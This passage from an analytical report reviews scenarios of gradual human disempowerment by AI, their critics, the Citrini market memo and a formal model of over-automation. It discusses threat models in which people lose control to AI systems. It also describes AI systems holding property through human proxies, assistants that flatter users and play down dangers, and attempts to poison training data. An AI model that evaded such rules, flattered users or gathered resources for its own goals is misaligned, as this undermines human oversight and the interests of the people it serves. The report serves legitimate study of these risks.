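The loss of influence can be relative or absolute. When it is relative, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose people start with all the income in an economy, and their income then grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 30 years their income is 2.4 times what it was, but their share has fallen to 14%. When the loss is absolute, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though output is booming.

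Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a kind of evolution in which ideas and habits compete to spread. Harmful ideas can spread only so far, because a community that adopts a ruinous ideology tends to lose out to others. If machines write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, this limit no longer holds, and an idea can spread even if it is bad for everyone who believes it. New ideas would also appear faster than people could learn to resist them.

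Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models can reproduce it so easily.

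A partial precedent for the state is what political scientists call a "rentier state", a country whose government lives on income such as oil revenue and needs little tax from its citizens. Such governments have less need to listen to the public. AI could put any government in this position, since most tax would come from AI profits. Automated police and soldiers wouldn't refuse orders the way human ones sometimes do, and surveillance might allow a government to stop unrest before it had any effect. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to work out which laws to pass and even what the law says. However, Norway is rich in oil and thoroughly democratic, so a government with other sources of income doesn't always stop listening to its citizens.

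### How each domain pushes the others

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these institutions will keep each other in check, even though governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. Their first reason is that influence can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence laws and habits.

A remedy in one domain can also make people depend more on another. Suppose that automation ends most wages and the government supports everyone from a tax on AI. People can still eat, but they now rely on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the government tries to protect people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they can say and read. If citizens get more direct power over the government, anyone who can manipulate culture gains more power over it too. Because the incentives to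 replace people are similar everywhere, people may lose influence in all three domains at once, leaving none they can use to repair the others.

Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI, rules that require human oversight, and norms against highly autonomous AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it. A country that restricts AI also risks falling behind economically, so the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence.

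The argument about shifted burdens is the best part of the scenario because it explains how a series of sensible repairs could leave people worse off. But it describes a tendency that other forces can outweigh. Pensioners, for example, already depend on payments from the state, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to upset them. The outcome depends largely on whether votes still influence governments when few voters work.

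Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial and say that it could plausibly lead to human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. They give no probability of their own but quote one from Critch. In 2024 he estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. His 2021 estimate was at least 10%.

### Where is the opposition?

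In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences credits both scenarios with including politics, culture and the economy, but objects that the people in them hardly do anything. He considers this a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. As he reads them, both scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, in which harm leads to more harm and nobody organises to stop it.

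He doubts, based on history, that society would be so passive. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in protest against power looms, and in the 1830s farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots. In an earlier talk, *Bomb, Roller Coaster, Tree, and Mistletoe?* (2025), he argued that models of AI progress also tend to underestimate the chance that it slows, stops or reverses.

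Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that he thinks the scenarios leave out or neglect:

- People act on their interpretation of AI, whether or not it is accurate. This makes room for performativity, the power of a description or prediction to change the thing it describes. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money and it does fail.
- People mobilise. Those who lose jobs or independence may form a movement against AI, while those who make their living from it may form one in its defence.
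- Early choices are hard to undo. An Act of 1846 settled a dispute between rival railway gauges in Britain, and decisions about training data or about who may download a model could have similarly lasting effects.
- Political systems differ. The European Union, China and the United States have different rules and institutions, so AI will probably spread at different speeds, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of influence that is global.
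- People form personal relationships with machines. In one experiment, children bonded with robots within days, even though the robots couldn't speak. Other people may feel that AI threatens their freedom and push back, a response that psychologists call reactance.

Only some of these mechanisms would slow the handover of decisions. Attachment to machines and a political movement of people whose jobs depend on AI would both speed it up. Early choices can entrench good or bad rules. The list therefore supports Jedlička's claim that the future could branch in many directions better than it supports any claim that people would keep control.

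His charge that both scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Both allow for opposition, though they assume that it fails. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she asks how to recognise when balancing feedback can no longer contain the damage. She also mentions citizens resisting the expansion of government surveillance, but governments respond with even more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues devote a section to checks and balances and discuss revolution as the public's last resort.

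Jedlička makes a stronger point when he complains that neither account describes the struggle. Its outcome could depend on the order of events. Automated police might well suppress a revolt, but a government first has to build such a force and pay for it. Millions of people may lose their jobs while the police are still human, and Kulveit and colleagues don't explain why the opposition would wait until the police were automated.

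The historical examples don't show who would win, either. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Britain mechanised anyway. He also warns against survivorship bias, since escaping earlier technological traps doesn't mean that societies will escape this one.

He sometimes judges the scenarios as if they were forecasts, such as when he says they are unlikely to unfold exactly as suggested. By the conjunction rule, that is true of nearly every detailed story. But Kulveit and colleagues partly invite this reading by writing that the risk could emerge from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives".

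### A reaction that comes before its cause

Jedlička proposes separating two events that people usually treat as one. A technological singularity is a threshold in AI development, such as explosive growth in machine intelligence, beyond which the world changes profoundly. A social singularity is a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of that threshold. The term covers only reactions powerful enough to redirect how companies develop and use AI, or how governments control it, so it excludes ordinary protest and slow regulation.

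The upheaval could therefore come before the machines that people fear and might prevent anyone from building them, which would make the prediction of runaway AI self-defeating. The warnings could also fail, and the technology could arrive anyway. Jedlička accepts that the upheaval could also fail, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power for decades.

The idea is useful because it accounts for how an audience reacts to a scenario. A scenario that frightens enough people may change its own chances of coming true, and the Citrini memo of 2026 showed that a story about a fictional crisis can move share prices. But the social singularity is too flexible to be a good guide to what will happen. It may halt AI, speed it up or entrench the companies that own it, and Jedlička gives no threshold for when a reaction is big enough to count. He acknowledges that he hasn't turned his mechanisms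 into a procedure for building scenarios. He also doesn't write the story he says is missing, in which an opposition forms and either wins or loses.

### How would a president lose power?

Other critics find the scenario of gradual disempowerment too abstract. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence once nobody needs their labour, but he finds it hard to see how the people at the top would lose theirs. He estimates that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. Like one commenter on Critch's post, he expects honest AI systems to warn such a small group in time for its members to make a deal, which AI could also help negotiate.

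Davidson asks which concrete choices would lead such people to give up their own power. He thinks that without an answer, the argument either depends on misaligned AI or ends with a small group of humans in charge. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned but every human loses power is ten times less likely than either of those.

He also objects, as Christiano does, that the proceeds of automation would go to human owners. Even if AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the revenue to people.

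Jan Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response* that property is only as safe as the state that protects it, so people without wages depend more on the state. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more, since property already depends on the state today. A colleague answered for Kulveit that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might. This is a good answer for ordinary people, but it doesn't explain how the leaders lose power.

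Kulveit used the British monarchy to illustrate how leaders could lose influence. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has practically no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. If government AI systems serve the state as an institution, a president might likewise end up approving whatever they prepare. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power so quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way with those examples in mind. If the comparison holds, leaders would lose power through open conflict, as Jedlička might expect, and the scenario would look much more like the sudden takeover that Kulveit and colleagues contrast it with.

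One of the co-authors suggested that leaders might accept a deal in which they enjoy a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI does as it pleases. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others, because those who refuse may lose their position long before the hundred years are over. The deal is the kind of concrete step Davidson asked for, and it resembles the skipped board meetings in Critch's answer to Christiano.

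The same co-author argued that the economy and culture could easily push each other away from serving people. Davidson wondered why the three domains wouldn't just as easily keep each other serving people, since they do so fairly well to begin with. Neither could show which effect is stronger, and much of the disagreement depends on this.

Davidson also wrote his own, more concrete version of the scenario and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several parts of the world, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for customers. Many people prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. They come to believe that an AI is entitled to spend resources on its own goals, however pointless, because this belief justifies what they are already doing. People who object are less keen to start AI companies, so they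 control less and less of the economy.

This version does need AI that is somewhat misaligned, but not AI that seeks power. It also answers Jedlička better than the original paper does, because a strong opposition might never form if people change their minds about what they want before they notice that they have lost anything.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, offers a different defense of the scenario in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. If people can't agree to pause the development of AI, he argues, they will find it far harder to stop everyone from using it. Officials who must approve decisions they don't understand can only slow things down, and their employers will probably replace them if they do. If the law forbids AI systems to own property, some of them will find people willing to hold it for them. Mowshowitz also rejects the assumption, which he attributes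 to the economist Tyler Cowen, that humans will own and therefore control every AI. He expects many people to let their systems act alone because this works better.

Mowshowitz is probably right that people would evade such rules, but a rule can be useful even if some people evade it. Many people evade taxes, and governments still collect most of what they are owed. Mowshowitz doesn't try to estimate how much evasion a society can tolerate before the rule stops working.

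### Resistance in 2025 and 2026

Jedlička can already point to some resistance to AI. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI in their work. Since then, protesters have gone on hunger strike to demand a halt to the most advanced AI development, and other opponents have tried to sabotage models by planting bad data for companies to train on. In surveys, the public expresses conflicting views about how AI will affect jobs and whether to trust it. Jedlička expects more resistance from workers, partly because AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers of 1811.

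China issued binding rules on generative AI in 2023, and the European Union passed a comparatively strict AI law in 2024. The United States relied mainly on voluntary measures, at least until 2025.

This is enough to show that society is not completely passive, but it is much weaker evidence that resistance has changed how fast people hand decisions to machines. Jedlička says the current protests are not large enough to halt the spread of AI. He also describes an opposite trend, in which more people use chatbots for company and companies sell toys with built-in AI, as well as apps that teach or even look after children.

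Balancing feedback can exist but be too weak to reverse a trend, as it was on Braess's road. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation in which AI allocates public resources. Without safeguards, people's ability to govern falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Procedures for challenging AI decisions and guaranteed attention for important problems extend this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it.

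Those figures depend on the equations Sahoo chose, so they illustrate the argument about stopgaps but don't test it. Even a delay could be valuable, though. Davidson expects people to understand the problem much better once it starts to appear, and to have powerful AI to help them respond. If he is right, ten extra years could give them enough time to find a lasting solution.

To find out whether resistance works, researchers would have to measure the handover to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems mostly make, how much money these systems spend without supervision, and how complex new laws become, which would indicate whether people can still understand them. If strict rules slow the handover, European banks and hospitals should delegate fewer decisions to AI than similar American ones. If European firms lose a lot of business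 as a result, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that competition will weaken such rules.

The number of delegated decisions is only a rough measure of lost influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, doesn't count deferring to AI as harmful in itself. Deference becomes disempowering if, for example, it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't authentically their own. The study connects this to gradual disempowerment through competition, in which teams of people and AI might produce work that conflicts with human values and still displace people who work alone, because the teams are more efficient.

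Davidson goes further, arguing that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is well aligned and more competent than people. Drivers who follow a good navigation app lose very little by delegating the choice of route, as long as they can tell when the app is sending them the wrong way.

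## The Citrini memo: a fictional crisis that moved share prices

Kulveit and colleagues give no dates for their account of how people could lose their wages, and with them their power as customers. A scenario from February 2026 describes a similar loss over little more than two years and gives dates and figures for most of its steps. Unlike most scenarios, it also affected the stock market, where shares in several companies that appear in the story fell sharply on the next trading day.

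Citrini (2026), a firm that sells investment research by subscription, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Sunday 22 February. According to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*, it was written by James van Geelen, the firm's chief executive, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor who supplied the idea. It takes the form of a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. Van Geelen and Shah call this "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface. At the end they return to February 2026 and say they are certain some of these events won't happen.

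AI doesn't malfunction or disobey anyone in this story. It works as well as investors hoped, and the crisis follows from its success.

### Layoffs that pay for more AI

In late 2025, coding tools become so good that a competent developer can copy the main functions of a commercial software product within weeks. Large companies can now threaten to build their own software when a contract comes up for renewal, and one buyer gets a 30% discount this way. ServiceNow, a real company that sells office workflow software, has a further problem because it charges per user. A client that cuts 15% of its staff also cancels 15% of its licences. In October 2026 ServiceNow reports slower growth and its shares fall 18%. It responds by cutting 15% of its own staff and putting the savings into AI.

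"Each company's individual response was rational," Citrini writes. "The collective result was catastrophic." In the memo, companies lay off office workers and use the savings to buy more AI, which lets them lay off more. The laid-off workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and buy AI to protect their profits. A firm that lays someone off loses only a tiny part of what that person used to spend, and other firms lose the rest. The revenue lost by other firms is an externality, like the delay that drivers cause each other on Braess's road, and is the basis of a formal model of over-automation.

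Citrini calls the process a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake", using "negative" to mean harmful. In systems terms, the loop is reinforcing feedback because each round of layoffs leads to another. The technical meaning of "negative feedback" is balancing feedback, which would be the brake Citrini says is missing.

The Citrini memo argues that companies could respond to falling sales by buying more AI, because doing so can lower their total costs. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. This is the best step in the memo because it explains how a familiar balancing feedback, in which companies usually cut spending when sales fall, could fail to limit spending on AI.

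By the same figures, however, only $15 million of the $30 million the company saves on wages goes to AI, although Citrini writes elsewhere that every dollar saved on staff went into AI. The company can use the other $15 million for profits, lower prices or other investment. How far total spending falls depends on what the company does with that money and what its AI suppliers do with theirs.

Reinforcing feedback also doesn't have to grow without limit. Suppose every $100 of lost wages causes another $50 in the next round, which causes $25, and so on. The losses shrink each round and total $200. They would grow without limit only if each $100 caused at least another $100, or if AI kept improving fast enough to set off new rounds. Citrini relies on steady improvement in AI and never estimates how many further job losses each layoff causes.

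The closest figure in the memo is that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary consumer spending by 3–4%, which looks too high. Citrini puts white-collar workers' share of that spending at about 75%, so if 2% of them stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5%. The rest would have to come from layoffs that hit the best-paid hardest, or from people who still have jobs but spend less because they fear losing them. Citrini mentions both, and both are believable, but the memo doesn't show how they add up to 3–4%.

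The effects also reach workers whom AI hasn't replaced. In one example, a product manager who earned $180,000 a year loses her job and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. As thousands of others do the same, wages fall for everyone who already did this kind of work.

### Shopping agents and home loans

By early 2027 in the story, AI agents on people's phones shop for them in the background. DoorDash, a food delivery company, used to rely on hungry customers opening the same app every time, but an agent compares more than twenty services for each order and picks the best offer. Developers also use AI to launch dozens of rival apps that pass 90–95% of the delivery fee on to the driver. Agents avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments by paying in digital currencies, which hurts Mastercard and American Express.

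This part of the memo comes closest to the subject of this report, since each agent only does what its user would want. But the money that DoorDash and the card companies lose goes to shoppers, merchants and drivers, who can spend it on something else. The agents do harm overall only if the layoffs and unpaid debts that follow outweigh these gains. Citrini describes the losses at length but hardly counts the gains.

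The debts turn a recession into a financial crisis. Investment funds have lent heavily to software companies on the assumption that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In September 2027 the customer-service software company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan, and its lenders value the loan at 58 cents on the dollar. The fund managers had said they could wait for such loans to recover, because their investors can't withdraw money early. But much of the money comes from life insurers that the managers own, and regulators decide that these insurers must hold more capital against risky loans. The insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market, and shares crash in November.

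By June 2028 the worry has spread to the $13 trillion that Americans owe on their homes. These borrowers had good jobs and excellent credit when they took out their mortgages, but many have since lost income, and home values in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year. The scenario does not include a full mortgage crisis, but if one follows, Citrini expects shares to fall by close to the 57% they lost in the 2008 financial crisis.

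The crash is less probable than the layoffs that lead to it, by the conjunction rule. A reader can therefore take the spending loop seriously without expecting life insurers to sell off their loans in 2027.

### What happened on 23 February

The memo invents troubles for real companies, whose shares investors could sell on Monday morning. The S&P 500 fell by about 1% that day, while American Express fell by about 7.2%, DoorDash by 6.6% and Mastercard by 5.8%. IBM lost about 13%, according to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), an essay that argues against the memo. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, had shared the memo with his followers, commenting, "And you think I'm bearish." Fortune (2026) reported that the memo had gripped Wall Street by 26 February.

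The memo was probably a major reason why shares in the companies it names fell. Food delivery and credit cards have little in common apart from appearing in the memo, and these shares fell more than five times as far as the index. Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, thinks the memo makes little sense but calls it "surprisingly influential" on the shares it mentions.

The memo is a much weaker explanation for the whole market's fall. IBM fell the most of these companies, and the memo never mentions it. Investors had also been selling software shares for some time. Citrini had described this selloff in an article on 11 February, explaining that many software companies were so expensive that "The threat of a threat was enough to reprice them." Investors were already nervous when they read the memo, and nobody can know how shares would have moved that Monday without it. A list of the shares that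 fell most also exaggerates the memo's effect, because it leaves out companies in the memo whose shares barely moved.

A story that states no probability can move share prices by making a remote possibility seem slightly more likely. Suppose the memo's scenario would make American shares worth 38% less than they would otherwise be. If investors raised their estimate of its probability by 2.7 percentage points, a 1% fall in the index would be the right response, since 0.027 × 38% is about 1%.

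This is a case of performativity, since a description of companies in trouble lowered the value of those companies. In the memo's story, software companies whose shares have fallen by 40–60% cut staff and buy AI because their boards demand answers, so a memo that pushed share prices low enough could in principle start the layoffs it describes. A one-day fall of 6 or 7% falls far short of that, and by June Citrini (2026), in *Macro Memo*, expected a continuing "US stock market rally".

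The memo could also help to prevent the crisis it describes, as Jedlička suggests that predictions of runaway AI might help to prevent runaway AI. Regulators who read about life insurers and bad software loans might inspect those loans earlier, and investors might stop making them. The price falls are evidence only that investors' beliefs or fears changed. They don't show whether the memo led any company to change its hiring or any regulator to change its plans.

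### Citadel's reply

On 24 February, Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, published a reply by Frank Flight titled *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. It opens in the memo's style, but with real figures. Unemployment was 4.28%, and job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year.

Flight objects to the timetable mainly because new technology takes a long time to spread. In survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, the share of people who used AI for work every day was fairly stable, whereas he would expect a sharp rise if AI were about to replace workers. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. He argues that AI may help to improve AI, but companies still have to reorganise their work around it, which they can't do as quickly.

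Citrini can reply that data from February 2026 are weak evidence against a scenario in which the damage becomes obvious only in 2027. The memo is also compatible with an S-curve, because the steep middle could come at any time. The objection still makes a recession by the spring of 2027 look much less likely, because companies would have to reorganise very quickly for it to happen.

Flight also identifies a brake on automation that the memo omits. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies use today. Rising demand would push up the price of computing, and once a machine costs more than a person for some task, companies will keep the person. The strength of this balancing feedback depends on the initial gap in cost. In the memo, an AI agent that costs $200 a month does the work of the $180,000 product manager, which makes the agent 75 times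 cheaper. The company would still replace her if computing became ten times more expensive. However, the $200 price is invented, and an agent that works all day on difficult tasks may cost far more. The disagreement depends on the real cost of such an agent, which neither Flight nor the memo estimates.

The most technical objection comes from national accounting. Someone buys everything an economy produces, so output always equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If AI raises output, at least one of these has to rise. Flight concludes that demand can't collapse while productivity surges and measured output keeps growing. He is disputing Citrini's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

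He is right about the phrase. Income from machines doesn't vanish but goes to the people who own them. But the rule holds in both depressions and booms, so we can't use it to predict which one will come. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 40. If $30 million moves from workers to owners, consumption from that income falls from $27 million to $12 million. Unless investment, government spending or exports rise by $15 million, companies sell and produce less, and the accounts balance at a lower level.

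The memo largely follows this pattern. In 2026 output grows while companies invest heavily in data centres, and by the second quarter of 2027 output has shrunk for two quarters in a row. Productivity can still rise in such a recession. If output falls by 2% and hours worked fall by 6%, output per hour goes up by about 4%. Flight accepts that owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. His stronger claim is that investment and government support would probably fill the gap in spending.

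Flight expects democracies to respond to mass job losses with new rules and spending. In the memo, politicians argue over payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing while federal revenue falls 12% below projections. Citrini points out that the United States ran deficits of 15% during the pandemic only because everyone expected the emergency to end. That precedent supports Flight's view more than Citrini's, because it shows that Congress can send money to households within weeks when unemployment jumps, though a slow rise might create less urgency. If the support had to be permanent, people would come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe.

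Flight ends by listing what a lasting collapse in demand would require, including "near-total labor substitution", no fiscal response and no limits on computing. That is less plausible than Citrini's scenario, in which unemployment is 10.2%, so almost nine in ten people who want a job still have one, and the government acts, though slowly. Fortune wrote that Citadel "systematically debunks" the scenario. It would be more accurate to say that Flight made the timetable look implausible and identified a limiting factor that Citrini had left out, while his accounting argument refuted a slogan rather than the scenario itself.

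He also cites the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that people would work fifteen hours a week by the early 21st century. Productivity grew much as Keynes expected, but people wanted more goods and services, and supplying these created new jobs. Citrini answers that every new job so far has needed a human, whereas AI is getting better at the tasks that displaced workers would move to. Evidence from past technologies can't settle this disagreement, because none of them could do such a wide range of office work.

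Bloch, in *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, made a similar case with a rival story. He copied the memo's form and its premise that AI keeps improving, but reached the opposite conclusion. A reader choosing between the two has to decide which feedback is stronger, and neither story measures this.

### Who profits from which story

Citrini makes money from attention. The memo was free to read and ended with a subscription button, while much of the firm's other research is only for paying customers. Citrini also runs a list of recommended shares, the Citrindex. Its 11 February article recommended makers of advanced materials and other physical goods to investors leaving software, and readers who took that advice stood to gain if software shares kept falling behind. Shah invests in AI, so he may benefit when people believe AI will be extremely powerful, even if the belief frightens them.

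Citadel Securities wrote its reply for professional clients and noted in the small print that it is not investment research. The firm makes money from trading and can do so whether prices rise or fall, so it has no obvious reason to calm the market, although clients who own a lot of shares may like to hear that the economy is safe. Shah used to be an analyst at Citadel, a hedge fund with the same founder as Citadel Securities.

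These interests are a good reason to check the figures, but they don't show who is right. Anyone can check the product manager's cost and the accounting rule, and the first dates in the memo have arrived, so readers can start comparing its scenario with events.

### The memo's dates for autumn 2026

Citrini gives several exact markers for October 2026:

- The S&P 500 comes close to 8,000.
- US job openings fall below 5.5 million, 15% fewer than a year before, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each opening.
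- The growth of ServiceNow's net new contracts slows from 23% to 14%, and the company announces that it will cut 15% of its staff.

The memo gives no unemployment rate for that autumn and says only that it "did not blow out". That description is consistent with HRD America's report that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, with hiring stalled and 6,000 fewer people on payrolls than the month before.

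But an unemployment rate can be calculated from the marker for job openings. With 5.5 million openings and 1.7 unemployed people for each, about 9.4 million people are out of work, or 5.5% of a labour force of roughly 170 million. At a rate of 4.0%, about 6.8 million people are unemployed, so openings would have had to fall to 4 million to produce the memo's ratio. The labour market was weak in the autumn, but almost certainly not as weak as in the memo's story.

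The memo is more clearly wrong about productivity. In it, output per hour is rising by October 2026 faster than at any time since the 1950s. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the actual increase at 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its range for the past two years. Layoffs that companies blamed on AI have also been small so far. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Unemployment of 10% would mean roughly ten million more people out of work than in November.

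Other parts of the memo's boom seem to resemble real conditions. Axios reported that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because of investment in AI. On 4 November, Citrini (2026) told readers in *State of the Themes* that shares were no longer cheap and investors were no longer gloomy.

Labour's share of income has fallen too. In the memo it drops from 56% of GDP in 2024 to 46% in 2028. According to International Business Times, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which put the year on course to be the first below 50% since records began in 1929. The memo's figures start from a different measure that gives a higher share, so comparing the 49.6% with the memo's 56% overstates the fall.

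### What a hit or a miss is worth

Citrini attached no probabilities to its markers, so nobody can score the memo as a forecast, and it said in advance that some of the events wouldn't happen. There is good reason to think Citrini meant this, because in June 2026 it was "medium-term bullish" on both the US economy and US shares.

Readers can nevertheless use the markers to adjust their estimates. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the spiral has started, and that a certain marker is 60% likely if it has and 10% likely if it hasn't. If the marker comes true, the estimate should rise to 24%. If it doesn't, the estimate should fall to about 2%. A marker that is equally likely either way should leave the estimate unchanged.

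By this standard, an S&P 500 near 8,000 and strong third-quarter growth provide very little support for the memo, because investors who expected a lasting boom would have predicted them too. ServiceNow's results are a much better test if one considers the reason for them. A slowdown because clients had laid off staff and cancelled their licences would support Citrini's mechanism, while one caused by a new competitor would support only the weaker claim that AI makes software easier to copy.

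The weak productivity figures are stronger evidence against the memo's timetable than against its mechanism, which is that companies will buy more AI while their customers spend less. If AI were already doing the work of many employees, output per hour should be rising faster than 2.1%. But the mechanism could start later than the memo predicts. Wack's oil scenarios had the right mechanism and the wrong date. The memo puts the start of the recession in the first half of 2027, so the main test of the mechanism is still to come.

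If readers count the memo's hits as foresight and excuse its misses as harmless fiction, they may give it too much credit, because any scenario with enough dates in it will look good by that standard. Anyone who cites the stalled hiring of November 2026 in the memo's favour should also mention productivity.

### A price on the scenario

On 25 February 2026, two days after shares fell, the prediction exchange Kalshi opened a market on whether the "Citrini scenario", a crisis close to the one in the memo, would happen before July 2028. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if official releases published in that period show that at least three of five conditions have been met, so its price in cents is roughly the percentage probability that traders give to the event. Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* reproduces the rules, which compare with the memo as follows.

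| Condition in the contract | The memo's world in June 2028 |
|---|---|
| Monthly unemployment rate above 10% | 10.2% |
| S&P 500 more than 30% below its close on the day the market opened | 38% below its peak of October 2026 |
| Zillow's home value index down more than 10% in a year in New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago, Houston or Phoenix | Down 11% in San Francisco |
| Labour's share of gross domestic income below 50% in the first published figure for any quarter | 46% of GDP |
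| Consumer prices lower than a year earlier in any month | Fear of a "deflationary spiral", with no figure |

Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026) recorded a price of 29 cents on 14 June, the same day Citrini declared itself bullish. The price had stayed between 26 and 32 cents since trading began. Octagon AI's own model put the probability at only 18.9%.

None of the conditions mentions AI, so a price of 29 cents does not mean that traders saw a 29% chance of the events in the memo. The financial crisis of 2008–09 would have met three of the conditions, because shares fell by more than half, home values collapsed in cities such as Phoenix, and consumer prices were lower than a year earlier for several months of 2009. A trader who thinks Citrini's loop is nonsense but fears an ordinary crash could sensibly buy "Yes".

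The condition on labour's share is also much easier to meet than the others. If the first published figure for the third quarter of 2026 was below 50%, like the 49.6% that International Business Times reported, only two of the other four conditions must now be met for the contract to resolve to "Yes". That would make it more likely to pay out than it was in June, even though unemployment was 4.0% and nothing like the memo's crash had happened.

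## A formal model of firms that automate too much

The Citrini memo describes companies that lay off one another's customers, but it doesn't show when a company gains from such layoffs or how much the companies lose collectively. In March 2026, a month after the memo, the economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas addressed both questions in *The AI Layoff Trap*, which cites the memo. They model the externality it describes, the sales that other firms lose when one firm replaces its workers with AI.

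### Ten firms with one task each

Suppose ten firms share a market equally, and each can automate one task. Automating saves the firm 30 but cuts spending in the market by 50, so every firm loses 5 in sales. A firm that automates alone saves 30 and loses 5, so it gains 25. If all ten automate, each saves 30 and loses 50, which leaves each of them 20 worse off than if none had automated.

Even a manager who understands the problem perfectly has no reason to hold back. Suppose she knows that the other nine firms will automate and that her firm will lose 45 in sales because of them. Her firm will be 45 worse off if she holds back, but only 20 worse off if she automates. Automating is better by 25 whatever the other firms do.

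A firm with no competitors would not automate, because it would lose all 50 in sales to save 30. Competition between just two firms is enough to cause the problem, because each bears only 25 of the loss from its own decision, so both automate.

In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, Ganz (2026) recognises this as Karl Marx's idea of coercive competition. Competition forces each firm to do what keeps it in business, even if this undermines the economy that all firms depend on. The algebra is new and gives the conditions under which this happens.

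### The full model

In the full model, *N* identical firms have *L* tasks each, and firm *i* chooses the share αᵢ of its tasks to automate. The table lists the other symbols with Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative values, scaled up here so that a worker costs $100 per task.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of firms | 7 |
| *w* | Cost of a task done by a worker | $100 |
| *c* | Cost of the same task done by AI | $30 |
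| *s* = *w* − *c* | Saving per automated task | $70 |
| λ | Share of workers' income spent on what these firms sell | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that workers recover through new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* | Spending lost per automated task | $35 |
| *k* | How steeply the cost of integrating AI rises | $100 |

The last symbol, *k*, accounts for some tasks being harder to automate than others. A firm starts with the easy ones, and once it has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs *k*α.

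Total spending on the sector's output is

*D* = *A* + λ*wLN* − ℓ*LN*ᾱ

where *A* is spending that doesn't depend on these workers' wages, λ*wLN* is what the workers would spend if nobody automated, and ᾱ is the average share of tasks that firms automate. Owners spend none of their profits in the sector, an assumption that Falk and Tsoukalas later relax. Each firm receives an equal part of *D*, and after subtracting its costs its profit is

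πᵢ = Π₀ + *L*(*s*αᵢ − ℓᾱ − ½*k*αᵢ²)

where Π₀ is its profit if nobody automates.

A firm's own choice makes up only one *N*th of the average ᾱ, so automating one more task costs it ℓ/*N* in sales. It keeps automating until the saving *s* equals this loss plus the integration cost *k*α. That gives the share each firm chooses for itself, called the Nash equilibrium (NE) because no firm can gain by changing its choice alone:

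αᴺᴱ = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

If the firms wanted to maximise their combined profits, they would count the whole loss ℓ. This gives the cooperative optimum (CO):

αᶜᴼ = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*

The difference between the two is the amount of over-automation:

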